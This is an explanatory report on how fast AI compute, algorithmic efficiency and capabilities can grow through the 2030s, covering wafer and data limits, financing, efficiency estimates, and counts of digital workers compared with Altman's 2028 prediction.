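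Processor wafers could become scarce later. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so compute growth of 2.5-fold a year requires about 1.56 times as many chips each year. If each chip takes the same area of silicon, by about 2030 AI would need as many advanced wafers a year as the whole world made in 2025. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but every maker of these wafers depends on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest features.

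### Data and the length of a training run

More chips help with training only if there is enough data to learn from. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a date in the same range. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run as large as Grok 4's would need about 40 trillion tokens. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in 2025, the text needed grows 2.2-fold a year and reaches 300 trillion tokens by about the end of 2027.

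If text runs short, developers can train on the same text more than once, add images and video, or train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. A shortage of text would limit one way of making models better, but it would not stop companies from running more copies of the models they have. It is also easier to get around than a shortage of electricity.

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs, and this source will run out soon. Suppose a laboratory wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot change its chips or methods once a run has begun. A longer run has more time to compute, but it must start earlier, with worse chips and worse methods. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute C of a run of length L is

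$$C(L) \propto L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is greatest when L = 1/g. With chips improving 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 4.5, about 1.5, and the best length is eight months. A laboratory that went from three months to eight would gain only about 40% in effective compute, and it could do so only once. If progress slowed, longer runs would become worthwhile.

### Finance

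So far the money has come mostly from a few rich companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They paid for most of it out of profits, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

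The Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). This is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, which implies a total of about $3.8 trillion. If AI spending kept growing 1.7-fold a year from $1 trillion, it would exceed that total by early 2029.

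In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that worries about AI companies had pushed major share indices down by 4 to 6% in three months, with little effect on other markets. Interest rates had also risen. In July the Bank had found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for other firms or governments to borrow.

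Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading laboratories. Anthropic was paying for compute and infrastructure at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in May, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. But Anthropic is only one company, and it is growing unusually fast. A fall in share prices could also make borrowing harder for all the laboratories at once.

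### Spending cannot grow like this for ten years

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output, which is now about $120 trillion. The table extends this spending at its recent growth rate and at the rate in the DeepMind calculation.

| Year | Spending at 1.7× a year | Spending at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
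| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | $39 trillion |
| 2031 | $14 trillion | $98 trillion |
| 2036 | $200 trillion | $9,500 trillion |

If AI spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would equal about four fifths of today's world output after five years. At the slower rate, it would reach $14 trillion in 2031, about 12% of today's output, a share that countries have devoted to a single purpose mainly in wartime. It would reach four fifths a few years later. So neither rate can last a decade if the economy grows at close to its usual 3% a year.

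One reply is that AI could make the economy grow much faster. If chips can do the work of people, they add to output, some of that output pays for more chips, and growth no longer depends on adding workers. Demand for AI is strong. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that token use has been growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce tokens grows 3.4-fold, and that the price of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026.

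However, for AI spending to grow 1.7-fold a year without taking a rising share of output, the world economy would have to double every sixteen months. At 3% growth a year, it takes 23 years. Even if the world economy grew 10% a year, AI spending at its current pace would equal all of world output in about 2037, only a year or so later than at 3%. AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, but that figure mostly reflects the building of data centres, not what the finished ones produce.

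The timing is also tight, because the economy would have to take off by about 2030, while companies can still afford to keep spending more. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion. In November 2026 it expected the trends to continue through 2030, but in May it had written that the scaling of compute could not be sustained "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

### If spending levels off around 2030

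Hardware would keep improving even if spending stopped growing. The table shows how much more compute companies would buy in 2036 than in 2026 if spending rose until a given year and then stayed level, with chips improving 1.5-fold a year throughout.

| Spending grows until | At the recent rate (compute 2.5× a year) | At the DeepMind rate (compute 3.75× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 58× | 58× |
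| 2030 | 450× | 2,300× |
| 2031 | 740× | 5,600× |
| 2036 | 9,500× | 550,000× |

The figures in the right-hand column for 2030 and 2031 are hard to believe, because they assume spending of $39 trillion and $98 trillion a year from then on. At the recent rate, spending would level off at about $8 trillion or $14 trillion a year, a very large but not impossible share of the economy.

The stock of chips would grow somewhat more than yearly purchases, because chips bought in earlier years would still be running. If each chip lasted five years, the stock would be about 700 times as large in 2036 as in 2026 if spending levelled off in 2030, and about 1,200 times as large if it levelled off in 2031. Both the stock and yearly purchases would grow less if chips improved more slowly. If performance per dollar went back to doubling every two and a half years once spending levelled off, yearly purchases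 would grow about 200-fold instead of 450-fold in the 2030 case, and about 390-fold instead of 740-fold in the 2031 case.

If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising threefold a year, 450- to 740-fold growth in hardware would raise effective compute to about 26 to 44 million times today's level, instead of ten billion times. Better algorithms would account for roughly two thirds of this smaller increase, counted in factors of ten.

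## How much do better algorithms add?

Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from less than twofold to about twentyfold, and threefold is only one of many. They vary partly because they measure different things and partly because the data are poor.

### Holding performance fixed

Researchers can't measure the quality of an algorithm directly, so they choose a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019 developers could match its accuracy with 44 times less training compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Later estimates for the same task, including those behind the threefold rate in the DeepMind calculation, are higher.

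Even 1.7-fold a year is fast by older standards. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, who examined several decades of progress in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace considered this range optimistic, because people are more likely to study fields where progress is fast and easy to measure.

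"Algorithmic" progress also includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models on every combination of seven model designs and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but the gains overlapped, so the combined reduction was about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

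The largest of these models took 10^19 operations to train, and Grok 4 took 50 million times as many. Patel and Han think careful selection of text may matter less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models cannot show.

### From threefold to sixfold a year

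The usual figure of threefold a year for language models comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their method assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any one time. But the laboratories with the most compute may also have had the best algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

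Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and arrived at sixfold a year. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and then related this score to training compute:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here C is the capability score, F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers looked at families of Llama models. Meta had trained each family in several sizes with the same methods, so a larger model in a family scores higher because of its extra compute.

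The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To raise the score by that much with compute alone, a developer would need about 5.9 times as much compute, or e^(0.297/0.168). The same figures imply that if training compute had stayed level, the best score would have risen by about 0.3 points a year instead of 0.55. Better algorithms and data therefore account for slightly more than half of the measured rise.

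The estimate of k comes from only three families of four models each. The two older families give yearly gains of fourfold and fivefold, but the newest gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. Following the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

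In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is that better algorithms bring a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This includes gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model skills such as reasoning through problems. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but finds a gain of several-fold a year credible because different methods agree on it. As a check, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that took the same compute to train and scores much better on the MMLU knowledge test. That comparison gives a gain of between twofold and fivefold a year.

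### Catching up is faster than leading

Some of the highest estimates describe how quickly developers can match performance that another laboratory has already reached. The researcher Aaron Scher tracked the smallest training run that reached each of several scores among models released between 2023 and 2025. The compute required fell by a median of 16-fold a year. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

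This method can produce absurd results when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. But the gap arose because xAI used far more compute than OpenAI, not because anyone made training five times as efficient in that month. One of Scher's own series shows a 30,000-fold yearly gain, partly because xAI released Grok 3 about a week before a Claude model that needed less training compute.

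Distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one, also makes catching up easier. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it does little to improve the best system. But it makes existing abilities take less compute, which matters a great deal for the total amount of work AI can do.

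### What it costs to run a model

Training efficiency measures the operations needed to build a model, not the price users pay for its answers. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. These figures use the price per token, so they overstate the savings when newer models write many more tokens before they answer.

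Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model had used. At a fixed score, the price of the best-value models fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026) puts the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks.

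Prices also depend on hardware and profit margins. To remove most of the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so no seller can charge much more than the computing costs. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. If hardware gets about 1.35 times cheaper a year, the two together explain a fourfold annual fall. The rest, a factor of 1.2 to 2.5 a year, would come mostly from competition. That part cannot last, because margins can only shrink until sellers charge what the computing costs them. A shortage of chips, like the one that raised rental prices in early 2026, can also push prices up.

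Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and used more tokens for reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per question. So a user who always wants the best model may pay more each year, even though last year's performance keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this extra cost may not last long for any given ability, since the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls so quickly.

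### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates come from years in which compute was also growing fast. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much of the measured progress depended on that growth. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes since 2012 reduced it 7.9-fold, and published estimates for changes they did not test brought the total to about 76-fold. This is far short of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study.

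A second experiment suggested that most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. When the researchers trained both, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If this trend continues up to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, the ratio reaches 352.

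Balancing model size and data better, using the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and the remaining changes together add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two largest account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute as training runs get larger.

The yearly rate of improvement therefore depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory keeps using the same recent type of Transformer while its training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical average. Its algorithms would seem to improve 1.63-fold a year when compared with an LSTM, but they would show no improvement when compared with a slightly older Transformer, because they would remain twice as efficient.

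These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if hardware growth slowed. If the advantage over an LSTM grows as a power γ of compute, then

$$4.1^{\gamma} = 1.63, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.35$$

If training compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the measured gain from better algorithms would fall to 1.5^0.35, or about 1.15-fold a year. Over a decade, that is a fourfold gain instead of 130-fold. New inventions would add to that, but nobody can predict when they will come. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which, beyond a certain point, better algorithms have no effect until there is enough training compute to use them.

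The experiments behind this argument are small. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results about five orders of magnitude beyond that. Different training settings might also have narrowed the gap between the two designs. The researchers did not test reasoning or other post-training methods, which have produced much of the progress since 2024.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many gains depend on scale but thinks the effect is small in the figures that matter most. AI companies probably compare each new method with one only a few months old. Their training runs grow little in that time, so growing scale adds little to the measured gain. This is fair for the companies' internal measurements, which they mostly keep secret. But the published rates of threefold and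 sixfold come from comparisons across several years, so the objection about scale applies to them in full.

### Progress without larger training runs

Recent evidence from Anthropic shows that models can improve quickly even when their training runs do not keep growing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家. He also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. That is less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, released in 2025. If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 operations by 2026.

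Outsiders had expected larger training runs. In March 2025, Anthropic told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

Post-training explains part of this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that a model's skill at predicting text after the first stage of training does not depend on post-training, the later stage. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well after the first stage, but o3 scores 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. A method that counts only first-stage progress would miss nearly all of that difference.

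So a slowdown in the growth of training runs would not necessarily stop algorithmic progress. But these runs are still far larger than the experiments on LSTMs, and they use only a small part of a leading laboratory's hardware. A million H100-equivalents working at a third of their peak speed could complete 10^26 operations in about three and a half days. Laboratories use much of the rest for experiments, and McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI research. If the total supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have to find new algorithms without the yearly increase in experiments they have had so far.

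Anthropic may also be unusual. McCandlish believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家.

### Ten-year factors and the ceiling

The table shows what each estimate would mean if it held for ten years. The last column shows how long a single H100, running at a third of its peak speed, would need in 2036 to train a model as good as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

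| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Gain in ten years | Training time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, design and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 91 | 100 years |
| Experiments extended to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 1,700 | 6 years |
| Older estimate for language models | 3× | 59,000 | 2 months |
| Capability scores and Llama families | 6× | 60 million | 80 minutes |
| Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10× | 10 billion | 30 seconds |
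| Catching up with an existing level | 20× | 10 trillion | 0.03 seconds |

The choice between these rates matters more than most of the uncertainty about hardware. If spending on chips levels off in 2030 or 2031, yearly purchases of compute would grow about 450-fold to 740-fold by 2036. Effective compute would then grow about a millionfold if algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year, and 27 billion to 45 billion times if they improve sixfold a year, which is more than the original DeepMind figure.

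However, the last two rows are hard to believe as ten-year forecasts, and the sixfold row has problems too. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a model trained with so little compute would have about 120 million parameters and fit in a file of roughly 240 megabytes. It could perhaps reason well and look facts up elsewhere, but it could hardly store all the knowledge in today's leading models. Rates this high probably describe a few years of quick gains from post-training and better data.

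Nobody has calculated how efficient training could ultimately become. The usual comparison is with the human brain, which Cotra estimates uses 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If training an AI to human-level ability takes 10^26 operations, the brain is evidence that a further hundredfold gain is possible, but not the 100,000-fold gain in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. At threefold a year, developers would achieve a hundredfold gain in about four years. Software might become much more efficient than the brain, but no example shows that it can.

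Progress could also slow long before any such limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data. It also estimates that leading laboratories have multiplied their research staff by about 2.3 each year. To keep that up, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need about four million after ten years, so the recent rate of progress can last only if each researcher achieves far more or AI does most of the research.

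So far there is little sign of a slowdown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted the part of METR's report that analysed possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how far that finding extends.

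## How many human workers could AI hardware stand in for?

To test Altman's prediction for 2028, we need an estimate of how much human work AI chips could do. Researchers have based such estimates on the text models produce, the number of AI agents that fit into the chips' memory, and the computing power of the human brain. The results differ by factors of hundreds.

### Counting tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. A digital worker is an amount of running AI that produces as much as one person on tasks the AI can do, so

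$$\text{digital workers} = \frac{\text{tokens the models generate in a day}}{\text{tokens that match one person's working day}}$$

To estimate the numerator, Epoch AI started from press reports that implied OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. Chips running language models reach only a small part of their peak speed (Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30%), so together these could perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures gave a similar answer. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% for other companies' software, that is 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

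The number of tokens that equals a day of human work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks from METR that take a person about an hour. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on such a task, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work, which would give 2.4 to 24 million workers.

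Epoch AI combined the two conversions into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom. The number of chips would take almost seven years to increase that much if it grew 2.6-fold a year.

The count is much higher with a smaller model. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. That is 1.7 quadrillion tokens a day. Dividing this by the speed of human thought gives about 7 billion workers, while using GPT-5's token use on the METR tasks gives 200 million to 2 billion. However, Kimi may need more tokens than GPT-5 for the same work, and the estimate assumes prompts of 8,000 tokens, which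 is short for an agent.

### Counting agents by memory

An agent is a model that works through a long task in many steps, for example by reading files, changing a program, running it and reading the result. The chips hold in memory what the agent has already read, so they don't have to process it again at every step. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, over 85% of the tokens agents use come from this stored text. Each agent needs its own share of memory, so a chip can run out of memory while it still has computing power left.

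Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from the fast memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 to 2027. They worked out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, this memory would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running leading models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so the lower figure becomes

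$$33 \text{ million} \times \frac{168}{40} \approx 140 \text{ million full-time workers}$$

and the upper one about 700 million. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, could support 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. The choice of model alone therefore changes the headcount by a factor of between 11 and 58.

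Engineers can measure how many agents a chip supports. NVIDIA describes a test, AA-AgentPerf, in which the testing company Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions, including the pauses while the agent waits for its tools. The score is the number of agents a system can serve at once before its answers become too slow. It doesn't measure whether the code is any good. Li and Bye likewise compare only working hours. Agents often work faster than people, so an agent can produce more in an hour than a person can, but the work may be poor.

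### Why agent capacity grew faster than compute

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for long tasks grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's index estimates how many requests each type of chip could serve at once if every agent had 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and added about 1,000 new ones per request. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the findings, gives a 90% range of 4.2- to 5.1-fold for the increase in capacity.

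The size of a chip's memory limits how many sessions fit, and the memory's speed limits how quickly they run. Links between chips also matter, because a large model is spread over many of them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips improved all three and can also calculate with numbers that use fewer bits. By Li's index, one GB300 does as much agent work as eight H200s, although its advantage in plain arithmetic is far smaller.

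By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only 50% of its peak computing power, so they could run about 2.7 times as many agents per unit of peak computing power as the other chips in use. This change of chip generation accounts for most of the difference between 4.6 and 2.6.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, a slower rate of growth than that of the whole stock. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, should bring only a 2.2-fold gain per chip over the GB300. The index may overstate capacity. In a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of the calculated output. An error of that size would halve the estimated number of workers, but it would not affect the growth rate if it were the same for every type of chip.

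### Comparing chips with brains

The oldest way to count digital workers ignores what any model can do. It divides the chips' computing power by that of a brain:

$$\text{brain equivalents} = \frac{\text{operations per second of all chips}}{\text{operations per second of one brain}}$$

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, examined the lower number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. One H100 runs at about that speed.

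Carlsmith based one estimate on the signals between brain cells. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and imitating each one might take 1 to 100 operations, so the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Other approaches allow for higher totals. Carlsmith put the chance that imitating the brain takes more than 10^21 operations per second at less than 10%.

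If a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the 15 million H100-equivalents counted at the start of 2026 would match 15 million brains. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it will match 8 billion brains in about six and a half years, in the middle of 2032. Starting from the later estimate of 20 million would bring that date forward by a few months. Slower growth of 2.25-fold a year, the rate AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected for the three years to the end of 2027, would push the date back to 2033.

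The uncertainty about the brain matters far more. The table starts from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and again assumes 2.6-fold growth.

| Operations per second for one brain | Brains matched at the end of 2025 | Year when chips match 8 billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 2027 |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 2032 |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 2037 |
| 10^21 | 20 | 2046 |

The later dates depend on growth that nobody could finance unless the economy expanded much faster. If spending on chips levelled off in 2030, the 2032 date would slip by about a year, but the 2037 date would slip into the 2040s.

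This method also gives a much lower count than counting tokens does. Epoch AI applied it to OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day and got about 100,000 workers. It describes this as around 500 times fewer than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio between the two figures is 70.

Part of the explanation is that language models need little computation to produce text. Human thought at 380 words a minute is about eight tokens a second. GPT-5 can generate eight tokens with roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations, hundreds of times fewer than Carlsmith's figure for one second of brain activity. But brains also do things that a token count does not measure, such as seeing, moving a body and learning on the job.

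### Testing Altman's date

Altman suggested that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more intellectual capacity than the rest of the world. If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 350 million H100-equivalents by then, compared with about 3.6 billion people who have jobs and a world population of a little over 8 billion.

For the token method, suppose the whole world used its chips as OpenAI did in 2025, when the company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them for inference. For the memory method, suppose one more year of shipments raises the totals for 2027 another 2.6-fold.

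| Method | Equivalent at the end of 2028 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, with GPT-5 | 2.2 billion workers | 130 million to 95 billion |
| Memory, with leading models | no central figure | 360 million to 1.8 billion workers |
| Memory, with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 billion workers | not estimated |
| Brains at 10^15 operations per second | 350 million brains | 3.5 million to 35 billion |

The brain range in the last row is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. By this method, Altman would be right only if a brain needed less than about 4 × 10^13, which is near the bottom of that range.

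With leading models, the hardware falls short of the human total, but the shortage is small compared with the speed of growth. AI would match the world's employed people about half a year after Altman's date by the token estimate, and the whole population a little over three years after his date by the brain estimate. If agent capacity grew 3.3-fold in 2028 instead of 2.6-fold, the upper memory figure would rise to 2.3 billion workers, still fewer than the number of people with jobs.

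Cheaper models reverse the result, and DeepSeek V4 Pro agents could work almost six times as many hours as all employed people. Better algorithms would have a similar effect on the token estimate. If the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability falls 2.5-fold a year, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, the hardware of late 2028 could support over 40 billion digital workers as capable as GPT-5 was in 2025.

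So Altman's date is plausible for the amount of work that a moderately capable model could do, and probably somewhat early for the best models. He did not specify which he meant by intellectual capacity. If the term includes work that AI cannot yet do at all, none of the methods can determine whether his date is right.

### Hardware with other jobs

Most of the world's AI chips are not running agents. OpenAI used more than half of its chips for training and experiments, and companies such as Google and Meta also rent chips to customers or use them for other AI applications. The memory and brain calculations, however, assume that every chip runs digital workers. If only 44% of the chips did inference, as at OpenAI, the memory and brain figures would fall by more than half. About ten months of growth would make up the difference.

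Some of the chips that companies ship may never go into service, as Epoch AI warns, and older ones wear out.

The use of digital workers also depends on demand. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute in their estimate served paying users at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless prices fell a long way or demand grew even faster, many of the agents would go unused.

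### Workers who can do only part of the job

Every headcount based on tokens or agents applies only to tasks that AI can do. The savings on those tasks can be large. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 could make a software fix for $1 to $10 that would take a human engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. But most jobs also include tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do 80% of the work in a job and a person must do the remaining 20%, each person's output can rise at most fivefold, however many digital workers there are.

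A task's difficulty doesn't reliably predict whether AI can do it. GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take, so one digital translator needs much less hardware than one digital programmer. AI has done much worse on longer office projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks, with the necessary information scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

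Tests on freelance work have produced similar results. The Remote Labor Index, built by the company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gives agents projects that clients had paid people to do. HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and that the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026.

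Both tests are strict, because a project with one serious fault fails even if most of it is usable. A person could often repair the fault in less time than the whole project would take, so the agent is still useful, but somebody has to check its work. A headcount of agents leaves out these checkers, and hundreds of millions of agents would need a great many.

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and Astra had the two highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

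## How fast are AI capabilities rising, and can one scale measure them?

Chips and efficient software are inputs to AI systems. Estimates of how fast the abilities of those systems are rising depend heavily on which measure researchers choose. By common measures, the progress from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5 in 2025 was almost nothing, or 20%, or 61-fold.

### From compute to prediction error

The best-established link between compute and performance concerns one narrow skill, predicting text. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to give a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law of training compute.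 Later versions of the law add a floor:

$$L(F) = E + \frac{A}{F^{\gamma}}$$

Here L is the loss, F is the number of operations used in training, and E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because some of the text is unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants A and γ to the results of many training runs. The 2020 study left out E and put γ at about 0.05, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, whether a laboratory goes from one chip to ten or from a million to ten million. The ten-billion-fold increase in the DeepMind calculation would lower it by about two thirds, if the law held that far.

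OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a recent model, both measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by 23%, and the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Because probabilities multiply across tokens, the newer model gives a typical 100-token passage almost ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it. All three figures describe the same improvement, and whether it is large depends on what the predictions are used for.

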